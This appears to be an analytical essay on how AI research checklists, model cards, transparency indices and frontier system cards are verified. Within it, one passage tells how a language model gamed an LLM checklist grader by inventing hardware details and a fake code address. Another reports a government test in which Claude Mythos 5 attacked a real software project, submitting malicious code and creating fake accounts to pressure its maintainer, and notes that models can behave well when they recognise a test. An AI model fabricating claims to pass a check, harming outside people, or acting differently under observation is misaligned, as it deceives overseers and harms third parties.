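Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the forms to make authors more accountable, and some conferences now do so. Under the current NeurIPS instructions, reprinted in *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), the organisers will reject papers that lack a checklist without reviewing them, and will publish the completed form with the final paper. As at the Nature journals, authors may answer "no" if they explain why.

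Publishing checklists does not ensure that authors complete them carefully. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the published checklists from EMNLP 2025, a large language-processing conference. Of the 1,809 forms in its main track, 281 (15.5%) contained contradictory answers. For example, some authors said they had not used or created any data, code or models, then said they had documented them. Authors had to explain certain "no" answers, but about 45% of those explanations were either blank, and therefore inadequate, or no longer than ten words. Word count is a crude measure of quality, since a short explanation may be enough.

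Some authors answered "yes" when asked whether they had discussed the potential risks of their work, but cited a "Limitations" section that covered only technical shortcomings. Jinnath and Zhao did not measure how often this happened. They also had no unpublished forms for comparison, so publishing the forms may have helped somewhat.

### A language model as checker

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which authors could ask the language model GPT-4 to check their forms before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline. The checklist by then had 15 questions, and authors had to justify each answer. For each question, the model received the author's answer and justification, the conference's guidelines and the paper's text. It returned comments and a rating, displayed to authors as either "no significant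 concerns" or "needs improvement". Reviewers did not see the results.

Volunteers used the assistant 234 times, for 184 papers. Every submission received "needs improvement" on at least eight of the 15 questions, and more than half received it on 12 or more. If nearly every paper gets a warning on most questions, the warnings do little to identify the papers with real problems. Of the 52 survey responses that described difficulties, 20 mentioned inaccuracy. *Use of an LLM as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, a later summary, reports that 46 of 65 respondents still found the assistant useful, although 59 had expected to.

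Authors resubmitted the same paper in 40 cases and changed at least one justification in 39 of them. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Goldberg and colleagues see this as a sign of substantive revision, but they compared only the forms, not the manuscripts. In the survey, 14 authors planned to improve their justifications, but only six planned to add details about their experiments, data or computing. The experiment, which also had no control group, therefore provides little evidence that the papers improved.

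The researchers then tested whether authors could fool the assistant. They gave a second language model the completed forms and told it to rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's feedback, without changing the papers. After three rounds, the average rating had risen on 14 of the 15 questions. Some changes were harmless clarifications, but the second model also invented a hardware description and a web address for code that did not exist, and the assistant gave both full marks.

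The assistant had the text of each paper and could have checked it for the hardware description. It evidently relied too heavily on the answers in the form. The medical expert who checked forms at *BMJ Open* used them only to find passages in the manuscript, and judged the passages. An automated checker that rewards a persuasive form encourages authors to work on the form, which is now very easy. *ConfReady*, by Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues, presents a tool that uses a language model to help authors draft their answers. Authors who let software fill in the form may also miss the reminder that the form was supposed to provide.

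### Running the code at STAI-X 2026

The organisers of STAI-X 2026, a smaller machine-learning conference, had AI agents run the authors' code before publishing the papers. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes this audit of 36 accepted papers, which contained 133 experimental results (74 figures and 59 tables).

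Authors first completed a checklist with a row for each result. They listed the script and command that produced it, the expected output and the running time, and stated whether the submitted materials could reproduce all, part or none of it. An agent then compared the code with the paper and ran what it could, with a limit of 30 minutes per result. A second agent reviewed the findings and judged whether the authors needed to explain or fix anything. People approved each request before it went to the authors and decided when to close it. The conference would not publish a paper with an open request.

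The audit led to 20 requests, or "issues", in ten papers. Fourteen concerned missing code, nine of them in a single paper. That paper's team had listed as available several scripts that were not in its submission. The team admitted this, supplied the scripts and corrected the form. The other issues involved missing data, code that crashed, or discrepancies between the code and the paper. All ten teams updated their code, and all 20 issues were eventually closed.

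| How the issue was closed | Issues |
|---|---|
| The agent successfully ran the code | 9 |
| The agent confirmed that the missing code was now there, but did not verify the full result | 6 |
| A human reviewer closed it against the agent's advice, with no further reply from the authors | 2 |
| The authors explained further and a reviewer checked | 3 |

Some issues were closed without the result being reproduced. In two cases, a reviewer overruled the agent. In one, the agent had reported a calculation as missing when it was elsewhere in the code. In the other, the reviewer accepted a figure redrawn from the authors' timing measurements, although nobody had repeated all of them.

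Many of the results without an issue were also unverified. In the first round, the agent obtained no new numbers or plots for 85 of the 133 results, often because the full computation would have exceeded the time or resources available. For 68 of those 85, about half of all the results in the audit, it judged that the authors did not need to do anything. That is reasonable if the authors have honestly disclosed that an experiment takes days or relies on private data. But a reader who knew only that every issue had been closed would probably assume that far more results had been reproduced. Even among the 48 successful runs, three led to a request to the authors because the output was incomplete or did not match the paper.

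In later repeats of the audit with completed checklists, the agent took a median of 40 minutes per paper, less than half the time the *BMJ Open* expert needed to check eight items in a manuscript. Dong and colleagues do not report how long the human reviewers took.

### Did the declarations inform the agent or disarm it?

Authors know things about their code that an outsider would struggle to discover. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers, which succeeded for 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, but a gap that large suggests authors' knowledge matters. But authors also want their papers published, and a declaration lets them tell the auditor where to look.

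Dong and colleagues tested what difference the declarations made by repeating the first round of the audit on the ten papers that had received issues. They ran it three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The ten papers contained 39 results, so there were 117 assessments with completed checklists and 117 with blank ones.

| Results judged to need author action, out of 39 | Completed checklist | Blank checklist |
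|---|---|---|
| First repeat | 22 | 28 |
| Second repeat | 25 | 29 |
| Third repeat | 21 | 27 |
| All assessments | 68 of 117 (58.1%) | 84 of 117 (71.8%) |

The agent's counts varied even when it received the same materials, but every count with a blank checklist was higher than every count with a completed one. If the checklists made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 20. The effect is probably real, at least for these papers, but it may be different for the other 26, which the experiment left out.

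Part of the drop was intended, because the agent had instructions not to request a repair if the authors had already disclosed a limitation that explained the problem. The rest may have occurred because the completed checklist helped the agent interpret the code more accurately and avoid pointless requests, or because the agent relied on what the authors wrote and missed real problems.

The audit records contain examples of both. For one paper, the authors estimated that an early stage of the computation would take six to ten hours and named a separate script for the final analysis. In all three runs with this information, the agent skipped the long stage, went straight to the final analysis and found that the script was missing. For another paper, the authors declared that a table should be assembled from saved results, and in all three runs the agent did so without rerunning the experiments.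 In one of three runs with a blank checklist, the agent traced the numbers back to the code that generated the data and found that it used a different threshold from the one in the paper. Luck may have played a part, since the other two blank runs missed the error, but the authors' instructions had led the agent away from it in the runs that included them.

For three of the 39 results, the agent asked for action more often when it had the completed checklist. In one case, the authors had promised a script that was missing, and the agent asked for it in every run with the completed checklist. In a run with a blank checklist, the agent also noticed that the script was missing but judged it not essential.

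Dong and colleagues conclude that the checklist gave the agent useful knowledge, but warn that it can also steer the agent away from problems. Their experiment cannot show how much each effect contributed to the difference, because nobody independently established which requests were justified. The 20 official issues cannot be used to judge the requests, because the audit that produced them used the completed checklists and would omit any problem that the declarations had hidden. Experts could resolve this by judging every request without knowing whether the agent had the checklist. Researchers could also plant errors in the code, including some outside the path that the authors declare, and count how many the agent finds with and without the checklist.

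In the meantime, a conference could run the agent both ways and have a person examine the differences. Human review matters in either case, because auditors also make mistakes. Dong and colleagues recount that the organisers of another reproduction project claimed a paper was wrong, then withdrew the claim after discovering that they had compared running times in different units.

### Records that authors cannot alter

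Even a successful rerun shows only that the code can produce a result, not that it produced the published numbers. Many experiments are also too expensive to repeat. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) therefore propose recording the original run in a form that authors cannot later alter or disown.

Their tool, K-Veritas, launches the author's experiment and runs alongside it. It saves whatever the experiment prints, computes digital fingerprints of the code (short strings of characters that change if anyone alters the files), and measures processor and memory use every second. At the end, it sends a fingerprint of the whole record to an independent service, which signs it with a key that the author never holds. The data stay on the author's computer. Anyone can check the signature, which stops matching if the author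 changes a single digit in the record. A conference still has to compare the numbers in the paper with those in the record.

The service also logs each run as it ends, including failed ones, so a reader can see how many times the author tried. Trial registries expose unpublished trials in a similar way. But the service doesn't log runs made without the program, so an author could experiment privately and record only the version that worked.

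Keita and Homan acknowledge other gaps. An author who controls the computer's operating system can feed the program false measurements. A script could also run heavy but irrelevant computation and then print numbers chosen in advance. The measurements can expose a crude fake, such as a claim of long training on a graphics processor that was idle, but they help little with short experiments. One public record covers a 1.8-second run, and the tool marked it as having too little information to judge whether the activity was consistent. Keita and Homan plan to add support for special hardware that could make false measurements harder to produce.

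The record is also no evidence that the experiment was sound. Keita and Homan cite a survey that found data leakage in 294 published papers. In a typical case, information from the test data gets into the training data, which makes a model look better than it is. A signed record of such an experiment would be genuine even though the conclusion was wrong.

Keita and Homan argue that the tool would still make cheating harder. An author can now fabricate a result with a text editor, but under their scheme would have to run real computations or tamper with the operating system. That seems right for authors who invent numbers outright, but nobody has tested how many it would deter. The public registry held 43 records when Keita and Homan wrote, and they estimate that conferences could require such records three to eight years after first adopting them.

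## Model cards for released AI models

### The original proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format in response to commercial models that worked badly for some groups of people, such as face-analysis software that made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. These faults were discovered only after companies had put the software into use. A card of one or two pages would warn people beforehand. It has nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that may affect performance (such as a person's age or the lighting in a photograph), metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

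"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends breaking down a model's results by group. One of its sample cards describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. The program's "smiling" labels were wrong more often for older men than for other groups, which an overall average would have hidden.

Mitchell and colleagues compare model cards to TRIPOD, a medical reporting guideline, but their proposal is less strict than a journal's checklist. Developers may adapt the sections and leave out proprietary details. They recommend testing models on public datasets so that others can verify the results, but they don't make anyone responsible for doing so. They acknowledge that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and that cards were unlikely to become standardised enough to prevent misleading ones. They suggest third-party audits as a separate safeguard.

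A reader can compare a journal's checklist with the paper it describes. A model card has no accompanying form, so a reader can only compare it with the model. Researchers have mostly measured how complete the cards are, which helps assess whether the practice improves documentation but not whether the cards are accurate.

### Which sections developers fill in

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish AI models for others to download. It has guidelines for model cards, but nobody peer-reviews the cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 (42.8%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used software to detect each section of a card by its keywords.

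| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained the model, but few described its limitations or how they had tested it. Sections on limitations and evaluation also became less common over time. This decline may reflect an influx of new developers rather than less candor from existing ones, because the number of models was doubling every 22 weeks and newcomers presumably wrote many of the later cards. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they predate ChatGPT.

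The software that built the models automatically wrote 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact. This makes cards more complete with little effort and doesn't depend on developers remembering to add the information. But it works only for facts that software can record, and developers can still edit the cards.

Even the low percentages in the table may overstate how much the model cards disclose, because a section can exist but contain little. When Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in the evaluation sections by topic, they found performance results in only 26.9% of the sections. Their method may have missed scores in tables.

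### Adding cards to 42 models

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card attracts users. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the paper then wrote a detailed card for each model, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, both for these models and for 92 similar models that received no new card.

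The researchers added the model cards in two batches, a week apart, and the results differed. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group (2.4%). Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both batches, and the comparison models were subject to the same holiday. With so few models, chance could explain much of the difference, so the experiment is weak evidence that detailed cards increase downloads.

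The experiment provides no evidence that model cards are accurate. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and a well-written card full of false claims might have attracted just as many users. The developers did not write the new cards either, so the experiment can't show how honestly developers describe their own models. If the effect is real, developers have a reason to write fuller cards, but also to make them flattering.

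### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic study of large developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. A company scores one point for each of 100 items it discloses about its flagship model, in a model card or elsewhere. The items cover the resources used to build the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use.

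| Edition | Companies | Who compiled the information | Items | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies | Same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies for 7, researchers for 6 | 100, mostly new or revised | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 seems to reflect a real increase in disclosure. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to report on every item instead of searching for the information themselves. The companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 items each. The eight developers scored in both editions gained an average of 19 points, ranging from one for OpenAI to 50 for AI21 Labs. There was no control group, so other pressures may have contributed to the gains.

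The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because both the items and the selection of companies changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine items unchanged and made others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now it had to list the ones it had specifically trained the model for. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, and some withheld information of a kind they had disclosed before. OpenAI, for instance, had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one for its newer model. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

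In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. Midjourney and xAI scored lowest, with 14 each. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Wan and colleagues note that many of these companies publish a model card or technical report, but that these documents generally omit this information.

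Companies also disclose more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) warned that this imbalance could lead people to trust the models too much. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only four evaluated the model's risks before release and published the results at the time.

### How the Index awards a point

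For the 2025 edition, seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six from public sources such as websites, model cards and regulatory filings, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored each item. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its scores and could correct or add to its disclosures, which raised the average score by 9.7 points. As in the *BMJ Open* trial, people supplied more information once someone told them exactly what was missing, although some of the increase may have come from correcting the researchers' mistakes.

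A low score can partly reflect how hard the information was to find. For the six companies without their own reports, the AI agent found relevant information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 items per company, and missed information they had found on eight. The researchers combined both sets of findings, but the 2023 edition did not use an agent, so it may have understated what companies had published.

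The scorers judged whether a disclosure was specific enough to satisfy the item, but nothing in the procedure that Wan and colleagues describe tested whether it was true. IBM, for example, put the cost of one of its models at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pre-training run. The scorers might have queried an absurd figure, but IBM would presumably have earned the same point if the true cost had been $15 million. Wan and colleagues say that outsiders would find this cost very difficult to estimate. IBM may well have reported it accurately, but its score of 95 is not evidence of that.

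A true disclosure can also be uninformative. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that training its model emitted between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon. The true figure may well lie in that range, but the range is too wide to be of much use.

A few items can largely be verified from the disclosure itself. When a company publishes its model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which others need to run the model), anyone can confirm that they are available by downloading them. The same is true of terms of use and change logs. A high score on such items is good evidence of actual practice, whereas a point for energy use or data workers' pay depends on the company's word.

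Explicit refusals to disclose are useful too, even though they usually earn no point. They are more informative than silence, like an author's admission that nobody blinded an experiment. In 2025, Google acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose 30 of the 100 items and gave reasons for some, such as protecting trade secrets. The 2025 Index does give a point to a company that says it lacks certain information and names the party that has it.

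### Comparing reported scores

None of these studies checked a sample of model cards against the models they describe, so they don't show how often cards are wrong. The closest evidence concerns benchmark scores, the results of standard tests, which developers often publish in model cards. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, developers and other sources. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was no other party's result to compare it with.

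Scores differed by more than 5% in 94 (51.9%) of the 181 groups of results where several organisations had reported on the same measure. Among all combinations of model and benchmark with results from more than one party, the share was only 7.2%, so the rate depends heavily on how the results are grouped.

Neither figure measures how often developers' claims are wrong. Two honest testers can get different scores because they worded the questions differently or used different settings, and the 5% threshold does not account for chance. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the detail a reader needs. Its summary of a version of the open model OLMo 2 records a score of 85.1 on a mathematics benchmark, obtained with eight worked examples in the prompt. A tester who gave the model no examples might get a lower score even if both scores were reported accurately.

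Developers seldom publish enough detail to resolve such disagreements. Ghosh and colleagues found 180 cases in which both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. In these cases, developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of them. Of the developers in the 2025 Index, only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests.

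Even an exactly reproduced score can be misleading if the test questions were in the training data. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

Dhar and colleagues proposed a standard summary with a section for third-party risk assessments and tried it on three models, using information the developers had made available. That section is empty in the summaries for OLMo 2 and Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba. The Qwen summary lists results on 11 capability benchmarks and none on safety. The gaps don't prove that nobody ran such tests, but they are easier to notice in a fixed template than in a card whose headings the developer chose. The original model card has no dedicated section for safety tests, which developers of frontier models now describe in much longer system cards.

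Claims about training data are particularly hard to check. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable openly released models and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A reader can therefore reject the label "open source" for any of these models, under that definition, by looking at what the developer released. But a reader without access to the training data has little way of confirming a model card's claim that the developer removed personal information from it.

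## System cards for frontier AI models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, is more than 200 pages long. It covers catastrophic risks, cyberattacks, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's welfare, and general capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers similar topics in a different order. Its early chapters cover whether the model has reached the company's risk thresholds in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

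Developers sometimes correct these documents after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September. According to its change log, the company replaced some health scores 19 days later because it had misconfigured the test. Readers who relied on the first version can at least use the log to see what changed.

Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in its September system card, so readers depend on the company for most of the results. They can, however, check some of the steps between a test and a release decision.

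### From a biology test to a release decision

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. The company judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In the September card, Anthropic defined a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a CB-2 model as one that could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

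In one test, participants used Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders scored their reports. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, one of a series of commentaries on system cards. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also found that the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how novel minor variations were.

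The estimated time saving nearly doubled from one model to the other, which suggests that the models are becoming much more useful assistants, but the feasibility scores suggest that the resulting plans would mostly fail. Anthropic's conclusion depends on giving more weight to the plans' weaknesses than to the time saved. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but objects that readers need to know how high a score would have triggered the threshold.

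| Step | What Anthropic disclosed | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A CB-2 model can functionally replace rare experts | The definition, but not what score would meet it |
| Test and results | Low feasibility, large time savings, errors of judgement | Very little without the submitted reports and the graders' scores |
| Risk judgement | The model falls short of CB-2 | Whether the published results support it, but not whether other results contradict it |
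| Release | Fable 5.2 for everyone, with biology safeguards; Mythos 5.2 by application | Who can get access, and whether Fable 5.2 blocks a given question |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the release terms. Outsiders can confirm that Fable 5.2 has safeguards by asking it questions, but they have to trust Anthropic about the results that justify releasing it with those safeguards.

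A published cut-off would help, although it would not remove the developer's discretion. In the September card, Anthropic reports testing how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a covert influence campaign. The score fell within the range the company associates with its second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, but simulated targets would have been just as much of a problem if the score had been low, and a developer has less reason to question a result it likes.

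### The STREAM reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". It gives AI developers a counterpart to CONSORT for one kind of safety test, benchmarks on chemistry and biology. The proposal followed consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 does not cover experiments that measure how much a model helps people, so much of the exercise with Mythos 5.2 would fall outside it.

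STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- what threat the test is relevant to, and what results would indicate a dangerous capability
- how the test was built and graded
- how the testers drew out the model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation
- how well the model performed, and how uncertain the result is
- how the result compares with that of human experts or another baseline
- how the developer interpreted the results

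Elicitation matters because a low score has several possible causes. The model may lack the knowledge or have refused to answer, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too few attempts. Only a lack of knowledge is reassuring, because a determined user could overcome the other obstacles. Readers cannot tell these causes apart if a report omits the testers' methods.

Some details of a biological test could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave these out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. If developers did this, part of their self-attestation would become a verified claim. Journals' checklists have no comparable arrangement. Apart from this, STREAM, like CONSORT, measures only how complete a report is.

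*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. For most tests, two of them independently checked the report against each criterion, and all three then settled disagreements. They sent their judgements to the companies and considered any objections. The companies had written the reports before STREAM existed, so the scores don't show how well the companies would have done if they had tried to follow it.

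Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for tests graded by people and those for tests graded by software, so the overall comparison used 23. Of these, 16 were at least partly satisfied in one or more reports, and eight of the 16 were fully satisfied in at least one. These counts combine the best practices from all the reports, and individual tests did much worse.

| Report | Test | Applicable criteria at least partly met |
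|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form Biorisk Questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-reported test | 5 of 19 |

No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example test question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have abandoned its conclusion about the model's capabilities.

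One private test of Claude Opus 4 had 33 questions on biological weapons and how to turn an agent into a weapon. Without an example question, a reader can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a complicated procedure, and the score means something very different in each case. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single question, with dangerous details removed if necessary. That would reveal much about the test without making the other questions useless.

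Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, the model outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison makes the results look considerably more worrying than Google's, which showed a modest improvement on the previous model. The comparison on one virology test is unfair to the experts because they took a harder version.

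The o3 report used the easier version of the same virology test, in which the model chooses a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran the harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so this was not a false claim or an avoidable mistake. But a reader without specialist knowledge would still have wrongly concluded from the report that o3 was no better than o1.

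Some of these gaps would be easy to close. For example, developers could copy the number of questions in a public benchmark from the paper that introduced it. Committing in advance to a result that would change the company's mind is harder, because it limits what the company can do later. The November 2026 judgement on CB-2 shows that this gap remains. Mowshowitz wanted the information about the threshold that STREAM calls for, which is what results would "rule in" a dangerous capability.

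Academic researchers who test AI models also leave out important details. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Of the papers available in full, only 18.4% gave the date of the test. Of those that tested reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. When a paper and a system card disagree about a model, readers often lack the information to find out why.

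### Late, thin and missing cards

The three reports that Reed and colleagues scored were among the most detailed of their time. Other companies had published either no report on their flagship models or too little about biology and chemistry for a useful comparison.

Even the leading companies sometimes released a model without a card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, telling TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). Google published a sparse first report in April, and the version that Reed and colleagues scored dates from the end of June. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model (TechCrunch, *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). xAI released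 Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

Google's explanation is weak, because members of the public could already use the model, whatever the company called it. OpenAI's is better, because a model less capable than one the company has already documented should add little new risk. But without a card, readers have to trust the company's judgement that the model is less capable. Under both explanations, the developer decides which releases need documentation, although laws in California and the EU have since begun to limit that freedom.

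Companies also use models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. Anthropic partly addresses this with periodic risk reports, separate from its system cards. Its August 2026 report covered an unreleased system called Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, which was already on sale. Readers who followed only the system cards would have underestimated what the company already had. The report described the situation as of 15 July, and Mowshowitz objects that a month's delay is now a long time in AI.

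### What the UK's test of Mythos 5 added to its card

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test run in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. During the test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. According to the institute, no harm resulted.

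The institute then replayed the scenario with variations. Telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. Yet when researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that it would be harmful. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's answers about right and wrong to predict how it will act. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. As models get better at recognising tests, even an honest report of good behaviour can mislead readers about how a model acts outside tests.

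Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 had come out on 9 June, only weeks before the test. On 25 June the company corrected the alignment risk given in the card's summary from "low" to "very low". On 24 July, Anthropic repeated in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, posed very low alignment risk. By September, the company had raised its assessment to "low" in the card for Mythos 5.1, explaining that recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The card's summary does not name the incidents, so the institute's test may or may not have been among them.

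The original rating may still have been correct despite the July test, because it concerned the risk of catastrophic harm, and an attack on one software project with the safeguards off is far from catastrophic. But the test does show how little readers can learn about particular behaviour from a single overall rating. A software maintainer who read "very low" in June might reasonably have assumed that the model would not create fake accounts to pressure him.

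Anthropic did not dispute what had happened. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This was a better response than that of the medical journals that refused to publish COMPare's letters about switched outcomes. Later testing also covered related behaviour. Mowshowitz's commentary on the Mythos 5.2 card includes headings on the institute's testing and on the model's tendency to publish harmful content in public collections of software packages.

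### Outside reviews and where their evidence comes from

System cards often cite outside experts who agree with the developer. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic rates the risk from automated AI research as low and adds that testing by METR, an independent research organisation, "produced findings consistent with this assessment".

This agreement is not fully independent evidence, because Anthropic supplied some of METR's main sources. According to METR's summary of the evaluation (METR, 2026), these included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also drew on its background knowledge of earlier models and had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. If Anthropic's figures had been mistaken or selective, METR might well have reached the same conclusion. METR's own tests are better evidence because Anthropic did not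 choose the results, but METR describes them as a complement to its primary sources.

For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) discloses that it worked unpaid and wrote the first draft of its summary, that Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final version. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. These observations date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. By the time they appeared in the card, METR had finished a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic, based on much more internal information, and it refers readers to that assessment for its broader view.

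That later assessment came closer to challenging the company's position. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as 3. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 had stated that the company's internal measures did not show that AI had produced a sustained doubling of the pace of development. In November the company again decided that its newest model had not crossed the relevant autonomy threshold, and Mowshowitz objected strongly.

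The estimate does not contradict the September statement, because 1.9 is just below a doubling, the two judgements concern different periods, and a temporary acceleration might not count as sustained. But the upper end of METR's range is well above 2, so Anthropic's conclusion is much less secure than it would be if the estimate were, say, 1.2. A reader told only that the model had not crossed the threshold would not know how close the judgement was.

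METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the February 2026 report. For this review, Anthropic gave METR a supplement that ordinary readers of the report could not see. The supplement included an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for signs of faster AI research. METR compared this information with its own earlier estimates of the length of software tasks that various Claude models could complete.

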